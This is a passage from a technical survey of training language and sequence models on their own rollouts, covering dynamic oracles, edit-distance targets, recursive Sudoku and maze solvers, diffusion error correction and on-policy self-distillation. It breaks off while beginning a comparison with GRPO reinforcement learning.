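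Some mistakes become unavoidable before they appear in the output. *Dynamic Oracles for Top-Down and In-Order Shift-Reduce Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2018) studies parsers that choose a phrase's type before they finish building the phrase. A wrong choice guarantees a wrong phrase later. The oracle therefore adds the error to the loss when the parser makes that choice and adds nothing for the later actions that carry it out, so the training signal falls on the decision that caused the error.

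Computing the oracle can be slow. Ballesteros and colleagues started from a parser whose dynamic oracle would have made training several times slower, so they switched to a slightly different set of actions for which the oracle takes constant time. With these actions, the dynamic oracle raised the share of English words attached to the correct head from 92.08% to 92.66%, removing about 7% of the errors. The original parser scored 92.40% with its static oracle, so part of the gain only recovered accuracy lost in the switch.

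They also found that following the parser's most likely action during training worked poorly, because the parser soon became accurate and then made too few mistakes to learn from. Sampling actions according to their probabilities worked better, and flattening those probabilities to produce more mistakes helped further. With pretrained word embeddings, the parser scored 92.78% when trained with the static oracle, 93.15% with ordinary sampling and 93.56% with flattened sampling.

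### Edit-distance targets

The same principle applies to ordinary text if edit distance measures the quality of the output. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018) uses it to train speech recognisers, which need to reproduce one particular transcript. The method, OCD, always trains on sequences sampled from the current model. For each prefix, it finds the next tokens that keep the final edit distance as low as possible.

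A table of edit distances provides these tokens. The table below compares each prefix of the model's AAB with each prefix of the reference ABCD.

| Model's text | (empty) | A | AB | ABC | ABCD | Lowest | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | B |
| AA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | B or C |
| AAB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | C |

Each entry in the first row and column is the length of the longer prefix. Every other entry is the smallest of three numbers: the entry above plus 1, the entry to the left plus 1, and the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the last letters of the two prefixes differ. For AAB against AB, the diagonal entry is 1 and both end in B, so the distance is 1.

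The lowest number in a row marks the part of the reference that best matches the model's text, and the target is the next letter in the reference. AAB is closest to AB, so its target is C. AA is equally close to A and AB, so B should come next if the second A is a surplus letter, or C if it replaced the B.

These targets are exactly optimal. Any alignment of the finished text with the reference passes through some entry in the current row, and later edits can only add to the distance, so the final distance cannot be below the row's lowest number. Copying the rest of the reference from the position of that number achieves this minimum.

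OCD divides the target probability equally among all optimal tokens and minimises forward KL. After AA, where B and C are both optimal, a model that gives B probability 0.9 and C probability 0.1 has a loss of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Ballesteros and colleagues instead maximise the total probability of the optimal actions, so it does not matter which one the parser prefers. Their loss for this model would be zero, because B and C together have probability 1.

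Sabour and colleagues compared several combinations of states and targets on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. The model wrote its transcripts one character at a time.

| Prefixes in training | Target | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | next reference character | 10.6% |
| Gradually up to 55% model's own | character at same position | 10.2% |
| Gradually up to 100% model's own | character at same position | 11.7% |
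| Model's own from the start | character at same position | 35.6% |
| Model's own from the start | one optimal character, favouring short output | 12.7% |
| Model's own from the start | one optimal character, favouring the right number of words | 10.2% |
| Model's own from the start | all optimal characters | 9.3% |

When all prefixes came from the model, choosing targets by edit distance instead of position reduced the error rate from 35.6% to 9.3%. Much of the 35.6% comes from the start of training, when the untrained model's prefixes have almost nothing to do with the reference. Introducing the model's prefixes gradually avoids most of this damage, but with position targets, ending with only the model's prefixes was still worse than training only on reference prefixes.

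The improvement over training on the reference was smaller, from 10.6% to 9.3%. OCD changes the prefixes and also optimises something much closer to the evaluation measure, so the improvement could have come from either change, or both. The choice among optimal characters mattered about as much. Training on only one of them gave 10.2% or 12.7%, depending on the tie-breaking rule, so a target that is correct but unnecessarily narrow can remove the gain.

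### Planners and solvers as oracles

If a task has explicit rules, a search program can find the best next step from any state. It may not need a known solution, since the rules and the goal are enough. DAgger used a planner of this kind to label states in Super Mario Bros.

Mazes show how search turns a single path into targets for every location. Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, train a small network on mazes of 30 × 30 cells. A breadth-first search spreads out from the start and records, for each open cell, which neighbouring cell leads back towards the start. Following these pointers from the goal gives the route. The route passes through only some of the cells, but the pointers cover all of them, including dead ends. (Their network predicts all the pointers together and does not walk through the maze, so the example concerns the labels and not rollouts.)

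A solver needs a measure of partial success once the goal can no longer be reached. For example, if a model fills in a Sudoku one digit at a time and cannot erase, a wrong digit leaves no valid way to finish the puzzle. A solver that searches only for valid grids then cannot provide a target. If the measure is the number of correct cells, the target for each remaining cell is the digit in the known solution.

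Solvers can also improve fixed training data without acting as oracles. Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, trained a language model on Sudoku solutions that list the cells in the order a solver filled them, and it solved 85.8% of new puzzles. This is still SFT, because the data contains only the solver's correct path, with no states that follow a wrong digit.

### The whole answer as the target at every step

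Parsers and speech recognisers cannot change what they have already produced. Some other models write a complete draft of the answer at every step and can change any part of it in the next. For these models, the best next draft is always the correct answer, however bad the current one is, so the known solution can be the target without any calculation.

This is the position-based rule from scheduled sampling, applied to a more suitable task. The cells of a Sudoku grid never shift, so each target stays aligned with its cell. The model can also overwrite a wrong digit, so an error does not put the solution out of reach.

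Small *recursive* puzzle solvers work this way. They repeatedly apply the same few layers to an internal state that can be decoded into a draft answer. With *deep supervision*, training compares the draft with the known solution after each block of applications, updates the weights, and starts the next block from the state just reached. The model therefore learns to improve its own drafts.

Mohamud and Ravanelli used 32 such blocks, each with 21 layer applications, on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. Their 5-million-parameter model solved 87.2% of the test puzzles. Without deep supervision, it memorised the training puzzles and generalised poorly. Deep supervision also gives a model many more corrections per puzzle, so this comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from training on its own drafts. On the Maze-Hard benchmark, the same kind of model reached 82.9% without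 deep supervision and 87.1% when it ran for more steps at test time.

Daulbaev and colleagues also supervise drafts at different stages, but choose the stage at random. Each draft gives a probability to every digit in every cell. For each batch of Sudokus, the model first runs for a random number of steps without learning. It then runs for a few more, and the loss compares the result with the solution. Because the number of steps varies widely, the loss penalises the model if it finds the solution and then moves away from it. The model solved 95.1% of the 422,786 test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme.

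Training a model on its own drafts does not ensure that it can recover from all of them. Some of Daulbaev and colleagues' runs settle permanently on a wrong grid. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in an earlier solver, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). In its standard form, TRM solved 86.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and it solved 98.1% when it ran for much longer. Restarting from altered versions of the puzzle, for example with a guessed digit filled in, raised this to 99.7%. The same weights could therefore solve most of the remaining puzzles from a different starting point.

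### Diffusion models that see their own errors

*Masked diffusion models* apply a similar process to text. They start with every token hidden by a mask. At each step, they predict all the hidden tokens and reveal some of them, usually the ones they are most confident about. In ordinary training, random tokens in a correct text are hidden and the model learns to fill them in. Unlike in actual use, the model does not choose which tokens are visible, and the visible tokens are always correct.

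*Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) removes the first difference with a method called PUMA. During training, the current model chooses which positions to reveal, but PUMA fills them with the true tokens. For an ideal model that reveals one token at a time, this produces the same mix of partly masked texts as actual use, because such a model samples each token with its true probability. The choice of positions depends only on tokens that are already visible, so it adds no information about the hidden ones, and the best possible predictions are the same as in ordinary training. With a model of 125 million parameters, PUMA reached a given accuracy on school maths problems in up to 2.3 times fewer training steps.

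A real model sometimes reveals wrong tokens, and PUMA never trains on these. PUMA makes the visible positions in training match those at inference, but it still has the same exposure bias as SFT.

*Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (Zhou, Wu and Zanette, 2026) proposes *Trajectory Correction Training* (TCT), which fills the revealed positions with the model's own predictions. The loss compares the model's output with the true sequence at every position, visible or hidden. If the model has revealed a 7 where the solution has a 4, the target for that cell is still 4, so the model learns to override its mistake.

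Zhou and colleagues trained models of 6.8 million parameters on hard Sudokus and on 3-SAT, a logic task where each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Standard decoding never changes a revealed token. Their own method, random remasking, repeatedly hides random parts of the draft and predicts them again. With a model trained with TCT, it also lets new predictions replace visible tokens.

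| Training | Decoding | Sudoku | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 48.7% | 90.6% |
| PUMA | standard | 50.8% | 79.6% |
| TCT | standard | 51.2% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary | random remasking | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| TCT | random remasking | 97.5% | 99.3% |

TCT helped little on Sudoku with standard decoding, and it did considerably worse than ordinary training on 3-SAT. Learning to override errors doesn't help a model if the decoding procedure then keeps them. Most of the improvement came from random remasking, which needs no special training. TCT reduced the remaining Sudoku failures from 6.5% to 2.5%.

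The quality of the model's drafts also affected TCT. When Zhou and colleagues revealed random positions during training instead of the ones the model was most confident about, Sudoku accuracy fell from 97.5% to 85.5%. They attribute the drop to drafts too corrupted to resemble partial solutions. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor results of weak software agents that controlled every turn during training.

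### Labels from the previous step or from the problem

After the model writes "60 + 48 =", the label can be either 108, the sum of those numbers, or 102, the value that follows from the original problem. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that this choice changes how a simple model learns.

One of their tasks is *parity*. The input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of certain entries, whose positions the model has to discover. The model works in stages, multiplying the relevant entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. If the relevant entries are +1, −1, −1 and −1, the first stage gives −1 and +1, and the final answer is −1.

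Suppose the model writes +1 and +1 in the first stage. A label computed from this previous step is their product, +1, which is a correct example of multiplication even though the final answer is wrong. A label computed from the input is −1, which is the right answer to the problem but not the product of the two numbers the model wrote.

When labels are computed from the previous step, every stage gets useful training from the start, and the model learns the whole chain in one update. If they are computed from the input instead, a later stage gets useful labels only once the earlier stages are correct, so the model learns one stage per update and needs four updates for 16 relevant entries.

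Lyu and colleagues first derive the faster result for reinforcement learning that rewards each step, and the slower one for supervised training on the model's own outputs. The labels cause the difference, because reinforcement learning can also proceed stage by stage if its rewards use labels computed from the input. Supervised training on correct prefixes learns everything together, since the two kinds of label agree when there are no earlier errors.

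The exact numbers depend on a highly simplified setting. The model has one layer, its structure already restricts each stage to the results of the previous one, and each update is very large and uses only the sign of the gradient. The general pattern more plausibly holds elsewhere: labels computed from the problem are misleading at later steps while earlier steps are unreliable.

However, labels from the previous step train only consistent continuations, not repairs. That is enough in the theorem because the model soon stops making errors, but a model that still makes occasional errors also needs practice at repairing them.

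### When a problem has several valid solutions

Using the whole answer as the target works best when there is only one answer. Zhou and colleagues justify TCT with a bound that pairs the model's drafts with correct sequences drawn independently of them. The predictor that minimises this bound ignores the draft and reproduces each token's frequency at each position, as in Huszár's analysis. For a Sudoku with one solution, these frequencies give the solution. But if AB and CD were both valid answers, the predictor would give each letter a probability of 0.5 in its position and could produce AD.

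Each Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has only one solution, but a maze can have more than one good route. Daulbaev and colleagues' model predicted the labelled route exactly in 92.0% of the Maze-Hard test mazes, and its pointers formed a connected route between start and goal in 99.7% of all the test mazes. In nearly all the mazes counted as failures, therefore, the model found a working route that differed from the label. During training, the loss penalises such a route as it would a mistake.

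Shi and colleagues avoid this problem in evaluation by checking whether an answer satisfies the rules of the task. TRM scored 91.6% on Maze-Hard under their criterion, compared with the 85.3% its developers published. The models come from different training runs, so the scoring may explain only part of the gap. Shi and colleagues also note that TRM is almost perfect on Maze-Unique, a set of mazes that each have only one solution.

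Dynamic oracles and OCD allow several next steps, but they measure success against one reference. After AA, B and C are both acceptable ways to return to ABCD, but neither helps if the model was working toward another valid answer. A designer with several references could compute the targets from the one closest to the rollout. For mathematical derivations, though, no list of references would come close to covering every acceptable wording and order of steps.

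### When no oracle is available

An exact oracle requires a way to score finished outputs and an efficient way to find the best score still possible from any state, and free-form reasoning tasks rarely have both.

Edit distance is easy to compute for a derivation, but it doesn't measure whether the steps are correct. After "7 × 6 = 48, 60 +", the closest match in the known solution puts 42 next, which would correct the error without acknowledging it. If the model writes 48 again, the target after "60 + 48 =" becomes 102. This matches the reference text as closely as possible from that point, but the arithmetic is wrong.

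Scoring only the final answer creates the opposite problem, because a language model can write "wait" and start again, so the correct answer remains reachable after almost any token. Nearly every next token, including the 48 that caused the error, is then optimal by the definition of a dynamic oracle. The parsing oracles are informative because a parser cannot undo an action, so a wrong action can make the correct parse unreachable.

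A more useful measure for reasoning is how likely the model is to succeed after each possible next token. One way to estimate this is to try each token, let the model finish, and score the results. Sabour and colleagues describe an earlier method, SeaRNN, that does this with one completion for every word in the vocabulary at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens left to write, computing the targets for a single step would require generating about 100 million tokens. Trying only a few likely tokens takes less computation but gives a less complete estimate.

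Diffusion models have an alternative that takes less work, because each step already contains a full draft that a program can check. He, Renz and colleagues (2025) point out in *MDPO* that human-written text does not record a sequence of drafts, so it contains no correct next draft to use as a target. They reward intermediate drafts instead. Their method scores each step by adding the draft's improvement over the previous one to the average reward of the drafts that follow, then compares scores across rollouts of the same problem. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a step that permanently corrects the answer scores 2 before this comparison, and a step that permanently loses it scores −1.

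Such losses are fairly common. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, solved 18.2% of the MATH-500 benchmark problems. For another 9.8%, at least one of its 256 drafts contained the correct answer, but the final one did not. With so many drafts, some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses. MDPO matched the best previous reinforcement learning method for these models with 60 times fewer updates.

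These rewards arrive at every step, but each is a single number that shows whether a draft got better or worse, not which tokens should have been different. To get a target for each token without an exact oracle, the designer can give a language model the known solution and the attempt by the model being trained, then use the resulting next-token predictions as targets.

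## How can a model that is shown the solution supervise its own attempt?

In *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), Zhao and colleagues use one model as both *student* and *teacher*. The student's prompt contains only the problem, while the teacher's also contains the solution. The teacher is no more skilled than the student, so a useful correction has to come from the solution and the model's ability to apply it to a half-finished attempt.

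### One update, step by step

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples asks for the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. The student's and teacher's prompts both give the problem and end with "Answer:". Before "Answer:", the teacher's prompt also includes a short worked solution ending in 14 and an instruction to understand this solution and then solve the problem "using your own approach". This instruction makes a fresh derivation, such as the student's rollout, a natural continuation of the teacher's prompt.

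An update then works as follows:

1. The student samples a rollout of up to 1,024 tokens from its own prompt.
2. The training program appends this rollout to both prompts.
3. Student and teacher each compute next-token probabilities at every position of the rollout. The teacher is a frozen copy of the initial model. It generates no text, so it can process all the positions in parallel.
4. The program computes the forward KL at each position, with a cap on the contribution of each vocabulary entry, and averages over the positions.
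5. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average, treating the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers.

Let $q_t(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, $\pi_t(v)$ the student's, and $\tau$ the cap. The loss for one rollout is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\min\!\left(q_t(v)\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{\pi_t(v)},\ \tau\right)$$

Without the cap, the gradient is very simple. A network gives each token a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the forward KL at position $t$ with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

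$$\pi_t(v)-q_t(v)$$

Training therefore raises the logit of every token that is more probable under the teacher than under the student, and lowers the others. Suppose again that, in the state ending "7 × 6 =", the teacher gives 42 a probability of 0.99 and 48 a probability of 0.01, while the student gives each 0.5. The derivatives are −0.49 for 42 and +0.49 for 48, so the update raises the logit of 42 and lowers that of 48. SFT on the correct token would give derivatives of −0.5 and +0.5, which is almost the same correction.

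Taken as written, the formula discards the largest disagreements and trains the student only on milder ones, because a term that reaches the cap $\tau$ becomes a constant and has no gradient. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss with $\tau=0.05$. In the example, the term for 42 is 0.68, so this cap removes it from the update. Only the term for 48 remains, and the derivatives become +0.005 for 42 and −0.005 for 48, which is a tiny push in the wrong direction. If the student already gave 42 a probability of 0.95, the term would be 0.04 and would still contribute its correction.

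The teacher's pass over the rollout makes each update slower. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, cite a measurement of 20.6 seconds per OPSD update for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight H100 GPUs, against 11.2 seconds for GRPO at the same budget. A whole run can still be short. Zhao and colleagues stop after 100 updates of 32 rollouts each, which takes about 15 minutes on four H100s with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They train only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Switching these off recovers the initial model, so the frozen teacher doesn't need a separate copy in memory.

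### What the teacher's preference measures

Suppose for the moment that student and teacher have identical weights. They then differ only in whether the prompt contains $y^*$, and the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for a token is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}$$

This is the *pointwise mutual information* between the token and the solution, given the problem and the text so far. The pointwise mutual information of two events is the logarithm of the ratio of their joint probability to the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero if the events are independent and positive if each makes the other more likely. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) interprets self-distillation this way.

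A token scores well if seeing the solution makes it more likely. After "7 × 6 =", 42 scores ln(0.99/0.5), or about +0.7, and 48 scores ln(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. An equals sign that was already almost certain scores about zero. These scores agree with correctness, but a correct step can also score badly. For example, a student might open with "20", intending to compute 20 × 6 − 3 × 6. If the student gives this opening a probability of 0.1 and a teacher that has read "10 × 6 = 60" gives it 0.02, it scores −1.6, although the method is sound. Words like "wait" also tend to score badly, since deliberation is less useful when the answer is already available.

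The identity is exact only if the model's prediction without a solution equals the average of its predictions with each possible solution, weighted by how likely that solution is. Language model training does not guarantee this.

The weights are also identical only at the first update, because OPSD's teacher stays frozen while the student changes. With $\theta_0$ for the initial weights, the log-ratio then splits into two parts:

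$$\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{\pi_t(v)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\theta_0}(v\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_0}(v\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}+\ln\frac{\pi_{\theta_0}(v\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta}(v\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}$$

The first part is the effect of the solution on the initial model. The second is positive for tokens that the student now uses less than the initial model did and negative for those it uses more, so it pulls the student back towards the initial model. This fits Zhao and colleagues' remark that freezing the teacher acts as regularisation.

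The student can never match the teacher completely, because it has to make the same prediction for a state whichever solution the teacher has read. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for forward KL without the cap, the best student predicts the average of the teacher's distributions across the possible solutions. The remaining loss is exactly the *conditional mutual information* between token and solution, which is the average of the pointwise quantity above. Suppose half the solutions to a kind of problem begin with "10" and half with "7", and the teacher always puts all its probability on the opening it has read. The best student gives each a probability of 0.5, and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, remains however long training lasts. The student can lower it only by memorising which solution goes with which problem.

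### Tests of the design

Zhao and colleagues tested most of their choices on Qwen3 models, which they trained on competition-style maths problems with worked solutions. They first compared forward KL, reverse KL and the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far the student and teacher each are from a mixture of the two, here an equal one. The scores are the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 12 samples per problem.

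| Divergence | Before training | After 50 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 36.7% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Reverse KL | 36.7% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 36.7% | 36.9% | 39.0% |

With 12 samples of each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, chance variation in the answers gives every score a standard error of up to about 2.6 percentage points. The changes under the other two divergences are within that noise. The gain under forward KL is more convincing, partly because the checkpoints after 25 and 75 updates also scored above 40%. But all three losses had the same cap on each vocabulary entry, which removes different terms from each loss, so the ranking applies to the capped versions and may not hold for the divergences themselves.

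Zhao and colleagues introduced the cap after noticing where the teacher and student disagreed. They sorted tokens into mathematical ones, such as numbers, operators and "equation", and stylistic ones, such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore". The table gives the average forward KL per token over ten problems in their training set-up.

| Model size | Style | Maths | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
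| 4 billion | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The gap was 6 to 13 times as large at a stylistic token as at a mathematical one. Without the cap, the student would mostly learn the teacher's phrasing. The cap kept the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from collapsing during training, though accuracy could still collapse after more than 100 updates. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the threshold, so it is unclear how much useful mathematical correction the cap removes along with the style.

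Some of this stylistic gap comes from a difference in reasoning mode rather than from the solution. Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a "thinking mode", which first produces long, self-questioning reasoning. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking mode off for the student's rollouts and on for the teacher because this pairing gave the largest KL on mathematical tokens. Compared with having the mode off for both, it also raised the KL on stylistic tokens, from 0.56 to 0.79 for the largest model. The log-ratio therefore mixes the effect of the solution with the effect of the mode.

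The next choice was whether to compare whole distributions or only the probabilities of the token the student sampled. In the sampled-token version, the log-ratio for that token serves as a reward. If the student samples 48 after "7 × 6 =", it receives −3.9 and makes 48 less likely, but the reward doesn't point to 42. Comparing the full vocabulary does, but requires storing a number for each of about 150,000 tokens at every position. With the 4-billion-parameter model and rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens, the full comparison solved 84.1% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight samples, against 82.1% for the sampled-token version. On HMMT 2025, another maths competition, the figures were 60.0% and 57.3%. With 30 problems, a difference of two or three points is less than one problem, and the sampled-token version also uses a reverse-KL signal, so this test shows little by itself.

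Longer rollouts did not help consistently either. Zhao and colleagues compared limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with the smallest model on AIME 2024 and 2025. They suggest that once the teacher has a long stretch of the student's text to continue, it can easily predict the next token and has little to correct. They also suggest that early tokens matter more because they settle the approach. The first explanation is less reassuring, because a teacher that agrees with the student late in a rollout may be following the student's mistake, as in "60 + 48 = 108".

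These settings also limit how far OPSD closes the gap between training and use. The student trains on the first 1,024 tokens of direct answers, but in the evaluations it can write up to 38,912 tokens in thinking mode. Although the training states come from the student's own sampling, they differ from those it meets in the test, and they never include mistakes that build up over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Because Zhao and colleagues cut most rollouts off before they finish, the method also cannot check whether an attempt was heading for the right answer.

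### Feedback in place of a reference solution

A teacher can also use the results of testing the student's answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) developed this variant, *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* at about the same time as OPSD. It suits programming, where running the code produces error messages and failed test cases.

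The student makes several attempts at a problem, and the environment runs them. For each failed attempt, the teacher's prompt contains the problem and the environment's feedback. If another attempt succeeded, the prompt can also include it as a correct solution. The teacher then scores the failed attempt token by token, as in OPSD. For a successful attempt, the prompt gives that same attempt as the solution, so the teacher mostly reinforces it.

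In one example, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and its code includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n," with no corrected program. When the model rereads its code with this feedback in the prompt, the probabilities it assigns to the code's tokens change mainly at the upper limit of the range, where the code needs to change.

Hübotter and colleagues tested which information helped most, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training. The table shows how many the teacher solved when it generated its own answers and how many the student solved after up to 60 updates.

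| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Output from running the code | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the student | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt to be scored | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the program's output to a successful attempt barely changed the teacher's own accuracy, but it improved the student by almost six points. A teacher's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its corrections are. Including the failed attempt in the prompt made the results worse. The teacher's answers then gave the same output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out, which suggests that the teacher was copying it.

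SDPO can make progress even when the teacher cannot solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model separately on each of nine very hard programming questions, updating it repeatedly as it attempted that question. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the unchanged model. On most of the hard questions they studied, the initial teacher's accuracy was zero. This qualifies Zhao and colleagues' claim that a teacher gives no meaningful supervision on problems beyond its comprehension. The teacher may only need to infer from an error message how a few tokens should change, and the next attempt can then fail in a more informative way.

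The two methods also differ in their losses. Hübotter and colleagues write SDPO's loss with reverse KL but use the Jensen–Shannon divergence in practice because it made training more stable. To save memory, they compare only the student's 100 most likely tokens, plus one combined entry for the rest. This did better than scoring one token per position, which lends some support from a second task to Zhao and colleagues' preference for fuller distributions. However, Hübotter and colleagues' preference for the Jensen–Shannon divergence makes it doubtful that forward KL is the best choice in general.

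### Should the teacher change during training?

OPSD keeps the teacher's weights frozen, which provides a stable target but leaves the teacher with the initial model's limited ability to use a solution. The obvious alternative is to give it the student's current weights at every update. Between these lies the *exponential moving average* (EMA), which moves the teacher a small part of the way towards the student each time:

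$$\theta_T\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta_T+\alpha\,\theta$$

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) uses one parameter, $\alpha$, to set how the teacher follows the student. The teacher is frozen at $\alpha=0$, always matches the student at $\alpha=1$, and is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's weights at values in between. With $\alpha=0.01$ and one EMA step per training update, the initial weights still make up about 40% of the average after 90 updates.

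Hübotter and colleagues compared these options and a *trust-region* teacher, which mixes the predictions of the initial and current models. Their results cover the same programming problems, up to the 90th update.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student's current weights | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| EMA, $\alpha=0.01$ | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Trust region, $\alpha=0.01$ | 50.6% | 45.6% |

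Copying the student's weights into the teacher at every update eventually makes training diverge. The split of the log-ratio suggests that this happens because the term pulling the student back towards the initial model vanishes when both copies have the same weights. If the student develops a bad behaviour, the teacher develops it too, so comparing the two no longer penalises it. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) calls this loss of an independent reference "reference collapse".

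The case for a slowly moving teacher over a frozen one is weaker. Students trained with the EMA teacher scored half a point higher than those trained with a frozen teacher. The trust-region teacher's lead was 1.8 points, with standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7 for the two scores, but that teacher is almost frozen itself, since at this setting the initial model gets 99% of the weight in its mixture of log-probabilities. Robert and Qader argue that freezing the weights limits performance, but any such limit is above the teacher's own accuracy. The student reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher that solved about 42% of the problems when it generated answers.

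*When Should the Teacher Move?* recommends holding the teacher fixed and refreshing it only after the student's reward has improved, so that the teacher does not change with every fluctuation in the student. However, according to Robert and Qader, the experiments behind this advice used an earlier checkpoint as the teacher and gave it no privileged information, so the advice may not apply to a teacher that reads the solution.

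### Where the idea came from

Vapnik and Vashist proposed *learning using privileged information* in 2009. In their setting, a teacher supplies extra information with each training example, but the learner doesn't have it after training. They adapted the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes. An ordinary support vector machine tolerates some violations of the margin and learns from the data how much to allow for each example. Their version, SVM+, predicts this allowance from the privileged information. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains that information about which examples are hard can let the learner's error shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples, a fast rate for such problems.

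SVM+ uses the privileged information to set the weight of each example, and the final classifier never has to reproduce that information. In OPSD, the privileged information influences the answer that the student has to copy. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) links the two methods by connecting Vapnik and Vashist's framework with distillation. A teacher first learns from the privileged information, and a student then learns to imitate the teacher's predictions using the ordinary inputs.

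Language models made the first of these stages unnecessary, because they can use new information as soon as it appears in the prompt. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) sampled outputs from a model whose prompt contained extra material, such as instructions, examples or step-by-step reasoning. They then trained the same model to produce those outputs without the material. This method is called *context distillation*. The teacher, which is the model with the extra material, writes the training text, so the student trains on states it might never reach by itself.

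OPSD and SDPO keep the informed teacher but train on attempts the student writes. Hübotter and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning the student on successful programs written by its own feedback-conditioned teacher. The fine-tuned student solved 42.7% of the programming problems, compared with 48.8% with SDPO. Training on the student's own attempts may not explain the whole six-point gap, because fine-tuning also teaches the student to copy single tokens, while SDPO teaches it to match the teacher's probabilities.

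### A robot that learns from the rest of the video

The same scheme works when the privileged information is not text. *HINT-WAM* (Phuong, Li and Wang, 2026) applies it to a robot model that learns from recorded demonstrations. The student receives the current camera image, an instruction and the robot's position. The teacher also receives the next part of the demonstration video, which shows how the demonstrator continued. Unlike a language model given a written solution, this teacher needs a small added network, trained beforehand, to use the video.

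The robot model produces a sequence of 32 movements at once by refining random noise in ten steps. The student performs this refinement itself, and the teacher's prediction for the same scene is the target for the student's intermediate drafts. Because movements are continuous, there are no token probabilities to compare. Phuong and colleagues instead used an *energy score*, which pulls the student's samples towards a sample from the teacher while keeping them spread out. Regressing towards the teacher's refinement steps barely improved on SFT. They attribute this to averaging. If the demonstrator might go left or right around an obstacle, the average of the two paths goes into it.

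On 90 simulated household tasks, the full method succeeded in 85.2% of trials and SFT in 78.9%. Success fell to 80.3% when the teacher was shown the future of a different demonstration, and to 80.7% when the drafts came from noised demonstrations instead of the student's own refinement. Most of the gain therefore required both the future of the correct demonstration and the student's own drafts. However, the student produces these drafts only while generating a single movement sequence. The camera images still come from successful demonstrations, so the robot doesn't practice recovering after it knocks something over.

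## How does it differ from reinforcement learning with a reward at the end?

Reinforcement learning and solution-supervised rollout training both use the model's own rollouts, so they differ mainly in the training signal. A reward at the end measures whether the whole attempt succeeded, but it does not separate good steps from bad ones. Per-step supervision gives feedback on every step, but it measures agreement with a model or program that has the solution rather than success itself.

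### One score for the whole rollout

GRPO gives every token in rollout $i$ the same *advantage*, which compares the rollout's reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and every token in the six failures gets about −0.58.

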